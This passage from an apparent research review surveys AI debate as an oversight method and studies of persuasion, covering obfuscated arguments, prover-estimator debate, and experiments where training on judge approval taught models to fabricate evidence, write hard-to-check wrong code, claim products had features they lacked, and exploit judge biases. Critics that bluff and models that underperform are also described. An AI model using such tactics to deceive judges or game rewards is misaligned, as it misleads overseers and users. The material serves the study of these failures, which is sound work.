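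When the copies discussed the debate without having to agree, those in the minority sometimes switched to the majority's answer. On juries of three, copies that had the true belief and the right answer gave up that answer to a mistaken majority 25.8% of the time, while copies that had the false belief and a wrong answer accepted the right one 17.7% of the time. On juries of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Before the discussion, the copies with the right answer were, if anything, more confident.

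Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones when both sides are equally skilled, which would contradict Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weak, because the difference was not statistically significant and the copies with false beliefs may just have followed their instructions more firmly. The pattern reversed on juries made up of different models with different assigned personalities. On juries of seven, copies that were right gave in 11.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for copies that were wrong. Discussion also raised those juries' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. It is unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personalities produced these results.

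### A critic that knows more than the judge

Results for model judges are mixed, but experiments by Elasky and colleagues in May 2026 suggest which judges a debate can help on tasks where a computer can check the solution. A critic helped in three of five pairings of models. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require working out a rule from coloured grids. One model wrote and defended a solution, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic. No model had to defend an assigned side, which made this condition harder to beat.

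Accuracy would be a misleading score here. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but useless. The team therefore calculated a score called F1 separately for correct and incorrect solutions, and averaged the two:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The judge that approves everything scores 82% on correct solutions and 0% on incorrect ones, for an average of 41%.

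The next table shows how much the critic raised this average. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which judges checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
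| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the top three pairings, where the critic was more accurate than the judge and the judge kept checking, the judges' scores rose to within three points of the critics'. The main benefit was that the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, without their rejecting many more right ones.

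In the bottom two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less once there was a critic, and tended to summarize its opinion instead. Because these two problems occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more. With only five pairings, other differences between the models could also explain the split. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points.

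This helps explain why a debate can fail to help a capable judge, although the test doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides. Before relying on debate, a developer can therefore measure whether the critic does better than the judge on questions with known answers, and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

Rebuttals made no difference here, but they may still matter when models learn from the debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes one such training experiment, in which an extra round helped more when the judge was weakened.

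### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All these debates were short, and the critic could often point to a specific mistake. But a long argument can be wrong without either side knowing where. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They had run debates between people about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string moves, and found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. To catch ambiguous claims, for instance, they let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent who had not seen the rest of the debate. But they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

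Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is a prime number, when in fact it equals 89 × 97. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its divisors, so suppose Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know the claim is false but don't know the divisors. An odd number this size that isn't prime must have a divisor between 3 and 92. Alice splits those 90 numbers into ten ranges of nine and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Only her claim about the last range, from 84 to 92, is false. Bob knows that one of the ten claims must be false, but not which one.

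Bob could try every possible divisor of a number this small, but no known method would find the divisors of a 617-digit number in a reasonable time, so he could only guess. If Alice splits each range that Bob picks into ten more, his chance of having picked the right range every time is one in ten after the first round and one in a thousand after the third. The judge sees Bob challenge one claim after another and fail to find anything wrong.

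The judge can't just side with Bob when he says an argument contains a mistake that is hard to find, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. Checking individual steps may not tell the two cases apart, since almost every step of the flawed argument is correct too.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime example would fool a judge in practice, since Bob could explain why divisors are so hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, they say, a debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for that claim, then repeats the process. After ten rounds in defence of a wrong answer, about five of the supporting claims will be false, and the debater can use them to defend almost anything.

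Length is a poor sign that an argument is dishonest, because honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. One had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out.

### Prover–estimator debate

The doubly-efficient debate designed in 2023 avoids this problem by having debaters write out their whole argument, which gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a different solution. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes like this:

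1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which smaller claims count as true in this round, and therefore whether the larger claim follows. This tests whether Bob's two sets of probabilities agree.
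5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they return to step 2 with that claim.
6. In the last round, the claim is small enough for a person to check, and the person's verdict replaces the random draw.

In each round after Bob's first estimate, Alice's reward is

weight × direction × (outcome − Bob's probability)

The direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The outcome is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. At the start, Alice also receives a small reward that depends on how much Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

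In the prime example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This fits with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either. Suppose she picks a range at random, says that 90% is too low, and a person then checks it. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9. With a weight of 1, her average reward is

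0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also averages zero. Hiding the flaw from herself as well as from Bob has gained her nothing.

### The assumption it needs

Bob could also cheat in this example. Suppose the number is prime and all ten of Alice's claims are true. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and say that exactly one is false. He then denies the conclusion entirely, though his estimate for each claim is off by only 10 percentage points. Alice can show that his estimates are wrong, but only slightly. With a thousand claims, each estimate would be off by only a tenth of a percentage point.

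Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its smaller claims cannot greatly change the conclusion. In their definition, if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true has a ρ of 10.

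Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies of a drug show it works. Suppose 200 of 300 studies do. At least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so doubts about each study must reach 25% before they can completely overturn the conclusion. This makes ρ equal to 4, and it would still be 4 with 3,000 studies in the same proportions.

The weights grow by a factor of ρ each round, so catching Bob late outweighs anything Alice lost earlier. Stability also makes training practical. If an argument had three rounds with ten claims each and Bob had to guess where the flaw was, training would need about 1,000 debates to catch it once. With a ρ of 4, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows roughly as 4³, or 64.

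An honest Alice also has to know the answer to every smaller claim and find at least one stable way of arguing. Otherwise, she loses even though she is right. The method rejects sound but fragile arguments because its rules don't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, so the method errs by rejecting true answers rather than accepting false ones.

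These guarantees are mathematical and hold on average, not for every debate. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main proof. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the correct answers, so in practice Bob would have to learn the strategy through training. The upper limit on the computation Bob needs grows eightfold with each extra claim per round.

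The proof also does not cover people who make systematic mistakes when they check the last claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. They suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where one wrong step invalidates the argument, and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

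## Training a model to convince its judge

Training a model on a judge's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing without making it right more often. Most of the debaters in the experiments so far had not been trained to win debates. In an August 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, a model learning mathematics from a judge's approval also learned to fool the judge, and adding a critic largely prevented this.

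### What an approval score rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score an answer by checking it, but for most other tasks someone has to judge the answers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers. They can't rate millions of them, so developers usually collect a sample of ratings and train a reward model to predict the rest. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model does the judging. Both methods reward an answer for looking right to the judge. A model that raises its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes, instead of doing the task better, is reward hacking.

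A little arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose a share c of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

average score = c × a + (1 − c) × b

If half the answers are right, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the average score is 60%. Getting 60% of answers right would raise the score to 64%. Making the wrong answers more convincing instead, so that the judge accepts 70% of them, would raise it to 75%.

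The gain from being right more often is proportional to a − b, the truth advantage of arguing before this judge. Once the judge accepts 70% of wrong answers, the truth advantage falls from 40 points to 10, and the same improvement in correctness adds only one point to the score. Reward hacking therefore weakens the incentive to be right, which makes further hacking relatively more rewarding.

### Human judges with limited time

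In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration with human judges. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY, the reading test Khan and colleagues used for their debates, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

The scores came from substitutes for human judges. For reading, the team used a reward model trained either on people's verdicts about similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, a solution scored a point if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people tend to check programs with two or three simple tests.

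The team then had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text, but it was far too long to read in that time. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Judges' error rate, before and after |
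|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

The share of right answers barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. Their approval also became weaker evidence that an answer was right, because people who accept 65% of wrong answers can accept right ones at most about 1.5 times as often. Before training, that limit was 2.4.

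The models made up evidence even before training, but much of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the made-up evidence included plausible statistics. The arguments no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and their errors of reasoning became subtler. The wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. One of them passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the official tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58% of the official tests, but its code was so clearly organised that people could easily find the error.

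The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with true correctness as the reward. The models then got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

### What a second look at the experiment found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. During training, it cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length, and in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story. So the model usually couldn't determine the right answer, and its score depended almost entirely on how plausible its answer sounded.

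Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but they used a newer Llama model, gave it room to reason, and showed the full stories to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

They blame the hacking entirely on the missing information, but another of their runs suggests it wasn't the only cause. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. Changing the model or letting it reason must therefore have made a difference too.

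The programming result may be more reliable. The software cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, although a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, the other reading experiment or any of the tests with human judges. They also accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

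Wen's team replied that they withheld the story deliberately, because real raters often have no time to check a long text. That is true of some rating work, but the original paper doesn't mention the choice. The reading experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its judge can find the truth than of what RLHF does in general.

### Customers who rate the advice before using it

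Raters may also lack information because they give their rating too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama models as shopping assistants, scoring them by how satisfied simulated customers were. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see which products had it. During training, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to customers fell below zero, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing.

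In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues measured how often such an assistant said that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew about the product | Said it had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Its details did not mention the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

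Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to say a product had the feature when it did as when it didn't. Afterwards, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a customer could learn very little from that claim. The training seems to have changed what the model said much more than the information it held about the products.

In this case, the team found a remedy. Another model simulated what would happen after the purchase, and the customer rated the advice only after seeing the result. Satisfaction and real benefit then rose together, because the assistant could raise a customer's hopes but couldn't change whether the simulated television had 8K resolution. Few political or scientific arguments have outcomes so easy to simulate.

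Competition for an audience can create the same incentive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. In the election setting, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation nearly tripled. This happened even though the models were told to stay truthful.

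### A stronger judge as the remedy

An obvious response is to use a better judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated the ratings of GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly strong model, as the truth. They trained smaller models to imitate those ratings, used the smaller models as judges in training, and then had GPT-OSS-120B rate the results.

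Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The two kinds agreed with GPT-OSS-120B about equally well on a fixed set of answers. But models trained with the quick judges scored higher and higher with those judges and lower with GPT-OSS-120B, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored very well with both those judges and GPT-OSS-120B.

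But when the team read the answers, they found that the second group had learned a standard trick that earned high scores without doing the task. The trick worked on GPT-OSS-120B and on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular public test. On that test, a model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time at creative writing and ranked above several of the best models of 2025. The trick worked even though the team had added a rule against such tricks to the judges' instructions.

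The reasoning judges had trained on GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, so they may have learned its weaknesses along with its standards. Either way, a high score from a stronger judge doesn't show that a model has avoided reward hacking, because the trick may work on the stronger judge too.

### Training with a critic

Another approach is to help the judge through debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate about stories hidden from the judge. This made judges more accurate, where an earlier attempt by another researcher had failed. Their debaters argued for assigned answers, half of them wrong. In the later DeepMind experiment, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues instead let the model choose its own answers and measured whether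 training made those answers more accurate.

The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The solver was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during the experiment. By itself, the judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

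The team compared three kinds of training:

- The solver wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right.
- A critic argued against the solution before the judge decided.
- A program checked the answer, so there was no judge to fool.

The same model played both solver and critic, with different prompts, and learned from both roles. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r, so one could gain only if the other lost. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, it would get 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the two versions with a judge, the team used the true answers only to measure the results.

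### Measuring whether the judge is still reliable

A rising reward could mean better solutions or a fooled judge. To tell these apart, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

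where TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects.

Here is an invented example with 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones.

| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 66 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
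| Judge's accuracy | 90% | 72% |
| Truth advantage | 74 points | 9 points |
| Matthews correlation | 0.76 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is again misleading, and the Matthews correlation shows the problem much more clearly. For any judge that does better than chance, this correlation is the geometric mean of the truth advantage, as a fraction, and the difference between how often accepted and rejected solutions are right. Before hacking, these are 0.743 and 0.774, which gives a correlation of 0.76.

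### What the critic changed

When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's Matthews correlation fell steadily. The solver had learned to write text that influenced the judge without helping to solve the problem, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained such text. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

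With a critic, the Matthews correlation held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The DeepMind team considers it more important that accuracy didn't fall after its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so can't know when to stop training.

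Slower training, rather than the critic, could have delayed some of the hacking. To keep the debates stable, the team used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Even late in training, however, the solver with a critic did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts. The comparison also includes only three runs without a critic and four with one.

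The team also tried simpler remedies. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy. Critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no more help than no critic. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding, from experiments without training, that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The critic here started out no better than the judge at solving the problems, so it probably had to learn before it could help.

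Giving correct answers was still an effective way to persuade this judge. In one test, the team instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction. The solver's accuracy peaked at about the same level as usual, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend.

The ability to fool the judge, however, carried over easily to new problems. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, models trained on true answers did much better on the problems they had practised than on new ones. Models trained on the judge's approval had a smaller gap in reward. The team attributes this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, while the mathematics varies. If so, even a few training problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to mislead it everywhere.

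### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, and the judge, which was biased towards long arguments, sided with it on almost every problem. Members of the team report in their summary of the work that accuracy then collapsed. The earlier formula predicts this, because if the judge rejects nearly everything, right and wrong solutions earn about the same, and the solver learns nothing from being right.

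The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for going over. This worked at all three lengths, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake. The team thinks debate training probably leads debaters to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

Even with the limit, the critics did not become honest. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end, because attacking them earned more reward. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the team weakened the judge, the critic mostly bluffed, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply nearly restored accuracy to the level of the normal judge with a critic.

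The DeepMind team accepts some dishonesty from the critic because only the solver's first answer matters after training. The critic is there to get the solver penalized for errors, and it can do that while also making false accusations, as long as these hurt right solutions less than wrong ones.

Rewarding critics for honesty may not work much better. In a separate test, the team used the true answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The same model could readily learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to convince this judge of the truth.

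### Critics that beat the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, and their critics exploited the judge much more. The critics learned to condemn solutions in harsh language whether or not they contained a mistake. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy rose anyway.

These two results are compatible because a solver learns from how its solutions score relative to one another. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, it rejects most correct solutions but is still three times as likely to accept a correct solution as an incorrect one. The judge has become a poor guide to whether a particular solution is correct, but it is still good enough to train on.

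The DeepMind team points out that the model in the other experiment had already nearly mastered its easier problems. The team thinks this is why those researchers weakened the model by restricting its reasoning. DeepMind also used more capable models and harder problems. Any of these differences could matter, as could the strict word limits, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. It is also unclear how much it helps to train the critic. Gould and colleagues (2026) selected the best of many drafts instead of training, and found that a critic improved accuracy but that optimising the critic added little.

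All these experiments with critics used tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, such as open-ended research, DeepMind's researchers suggest treating a more powerful model's judgments as correct when measuring whether debate works. The experiment with GPT-OSS-120B shows the risk in that plan, because a trick learned by training against a weak judge can also fool a stronger one.

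## How an evaluator can tell a sound argument from a persuasive error

Reading an argument is a poor way to judge whether it is sound, because a persuasive error can be just as clear, confident and full of accurate claims. A more reliable approach is to test the persuader on questions with known answers, make it argue both sides, and compare how often it succeeds with each side. Other methods help explain the result or handle questions that nobody has answered yet. Most of these methods take more work than asking a person or a model to rate the argument.

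### Why ratings of argument quality are not enough

Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, combined earlier theories of good argument into three kinds of quality.

| Kind of quality | What a rater has to decide |
|---|---|
| Logical | Whether the premises are believable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion |
| Rhetorical | Whether the argument persuades its audience, for instance by being clear, credible or moving |
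| Dialectical | Whether the argument helps to settle the issue, which includes answering the objections one would expect |

Rhetorical quality means persuasiveness, so a high score for it is no evidence of truth. Logical quality is closer to what an evaluator wants, but raters can only judge it with the knowledge they have. In the quiz question about sinks, for example, a persuader can cite the Coriolis effect on storms. This premise is true and relevant, but raters who don't know how weak the effect is in a sink will also find it sufficient and give a false conclusion a high mark. Rating dialectical quality would expose the flaw only if the rater can think of the objection.

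Experts don't agree much about which arguments are persuasive either. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked two law graduates which of two legal arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, or 56%, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance.

### Model judges swayed by order, repetition and labels

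Model judges are cheaper than law graduates, but they respond to features unrelated to the merits. In a study first published in April 2026 and later extended, Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so there was no accepted right answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model versions, some overlapping with those four, then read the facts and one argument from each side, and decided the case.

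Each advocate argued either side at random. A judge that looked only at the merits would therefore let every advocate win about half the time, and any departure from half must come from who was arguing. For two advocates, the measure is

persuadability = |wins of the first − wins of the second| / (2 × number of cases)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the result is 0.25. GPT-5.1 was generally the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest. In the most uneven pairing, the better advocate won between 63% and 91% of cases, depending on the judge.

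A low score on this measure can mean that a judge thinks independently or that it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. The team ran two more tests to distinguish these possibilities. In one, they reversed the order of the two sides. In the other, each judge decided the case without any arguments and then read an argument against its verdict.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Times it chose the side presented first | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
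|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer reasoning | 11% | 51% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 51% | 17% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano was among the least persuadable judges when given both sides, but the table shows that its verdicts were simply inconsistent. It chose the side presented first about half the time, so a check for an average preference would have found nothing wrong. An evaluator can detect the problem only by running the same case in both orders and comparing the verdicts. The most consistent judge still reversed its verdict in one case in nine when the order changed.

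The substance of the arguments did have some effect. An advocate given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments beat a copy of itself without the summary in all eight match-ups, but mostly by small margins. The models consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither law graduate ranked it last, so the models were also responding to something that the graduates were not.

Repetition can also lead a model to accept a false claim. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a scheduling task in which hostile agents falsely told other models that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases where models had believed this and asked them again. With the full conversation, the models gave the false answer 58% of the time. With the repeated claims removed, they gave it 2% of the time. Removing only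 the most influential message lowered the rate to just 50%, so the models were relying on the repetition.

A claim's stated source can also sway a model. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, had four models rate 12 statements about health, then showed them a contrary claim. They varied the supposed source from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the supposed evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source alone produced a larger shift in the ratings. None of the models shifted much on clearly false statements. They were easier to sway on statements that exaggerated a real effect or left out the exceptions, which are probably the ones an evaluator most needs a judge for.

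An evaluator can reduce these effects by hiding the sources' names while the judge weighs the evidence, deleting repeats, and accepting only verdicts that stay the same when the order changes. The evaluator can also test the judge on cases with known answers first, and measure its reliability with the Matthews correlation instead of plain accuracy.

### Hedging as a sign of a false position

A persuader's wording might reveal that its case is weak. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) had groups of 32 copies of Llama 3.1 8B exchange short messages about four false claims on climate and energy. Messages defending the claims averaged 0.12 to 1.49 hedges, such as "may" or "might", while messages rejecting them averaged 0.04 to 0.08. For each claim, the wrong side hedged at least three times as much.

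This evidence comes from one small model and four claims. The wrong side always affirmed the claim, so the hedging could have come from affirming a claim rather than from being wrong. The highest figure also comes from a cautiously worded claim, that ocean acidification is "often" found to be harmless. The hedging did not prevent the model from being misled. It gave the right answer in at most 17% of trials after reading messages from the wrong side, compared with 100% after messages from the right side.

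In ordinary answers, where nobody has assigned a side, hedging is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers 40% of the time. But a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would have accepted about three quarters of the errors. If you picked one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed that the more hedged one was wrong, you would be right about 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

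Training a persuader would probably remove even this signal. Hedges are easy to remove without changing the argument, and training that rewards convincing a judge will remove them if they make the judge doubtful. The training experiments with human judges suggest the same, since the models' errors became harder to spot as approval rose. Nobody in these two studies trained the persuader, so we don't know how quickly hedging would disappear. Using hedges as a test is also risky, because if developers penalise models for hedging, honest models will learn to hide their doubts too.

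### Arguing both sides of questions with known answers

In the basic test, an evaluator gives a persuader a question with two possible answers, has it argue for the true answer with some listeners and the false answer with others, and reports the two success rates separately. The evaluator doesn't have to judge the quality of any argument. If the rates are nearly equal, the persuader's success is no guide to the truth. A single average would hide the difference between the rates, because a model that convinces 70% of listeners of either answer has the same average as one that convinces 90% when arguing for the true answer and 50% when arguing for the false one.

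The wording of the questions can distort the result when the listeners are models. Fukushima's groups mostly ended up affirming the false claims. When Fukushima reworded the claims so that affirming them was correct, for example by changing "Sea level rise is decelerating" to "Sea level rise is not decelerating", at least 98% of the copies on average ended on the right side. The groups were agreeing with whatever the sentence asserted. A larger Llama model showed no detectable bias, but an evaluator who writes every true answer as an affirmation could mistake this bias for a large truth advantage, so half of the true answers should be denials.

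Some of the questions should also be ones the model reliably gets wrong when nobody assigns it a side. Otherwise, the evaluator could mistake an advantage for the model's default answers for an advantage for the truth. Such questions are getting harder to find as models improve.

The method doubles the number of conversations, and listeners who have heard a false case need a correction afterwards. Someone also has to check that the answer key is right and that the listeners don't already know the answers. The method's main limitation is that it tests the persuader on settled questions. An evaluator can only guess whether the same truth advantage holds for a disputed forecast or a new scientific claim, though the test makes that guess better informed.

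### Checking the claims, the inference and the omissions

Two success rates can show that a model persuades people of falsehoods, but not how it does so. To learn how, an evaluator has to analyze the arguments in three steps.

1. List every factual claim and check it against a source.
2. Suppose that all the claims are true, and ask whether the conclusion would follow.
3. Look for the strongest evidence against the conclusion, and ask whether adding it would change the verdict.

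The first step, checking claims, catches invented studies and wrong figures. Most of the large experiments stop there because it is the easiest step to automate. The second step catches bad inferences, such as the argument that aircraft trails must be sinister because the US Navy once released bacteria over San Francisco. Only the third step is designed to catch paltering.

It helps if different people do the second and third steps, because someone who has just confirmed twenty claims may be inclined to trust the conclusion drawn from them. The person who looks for missing evidence should ideally start from the question rather than the argument, since the argument affects which facts seem relevant.

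The third step works only as well as the checker's knowledge or search, because no one can notice the absence of a fact they have never heard of. It is also slow. A program can confirm a date in seconds, but an expert may need hours to find the study that a persuader left out. Using a model as the checker saves expert time, but *Trust but Verify* (2026), which has one model question another's answer over several rounds, warns that a model working near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments or miss the flaw in bad ones.

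### Separating refusals from failures

A model can fail to persuade because it argued badly or because it refused to argue. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that five of the seven academic studies whose tests they adapted did not mention refusals. Of the other two, one counted refusals as failed outputs and the other measured them separately.

Before calculating anything, an evaluator should sort the conversations by whether the model argued for its assigned side, declined, or argued for the opposite side. Declining and arguing for the opposite side affect the listener differently. A conversation in which the model starts arguing for its assigned side but gives up halfway should count as a failed attempt, because the model tried and could not sustain the position.

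Raters can agree closely and still get this sorting wrong, because they may both be following the same wrong rule. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, both raters marked many replies that only asked for the missing detail as incorrect answers, so their high agreement did not reveal the mistake. A later audit of the 1,420 factual replies reclassified 247 as refusals or requests for clarification.

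Sorting refusals takes little more than reading time, and a model can do a first pass. But sorting won't detect a model that accepts the task and argues less well than it can. Such a model looks incapable, though a different prompt or further training could probably draw much better arguments from it.

### Equal length and an equal number of claims

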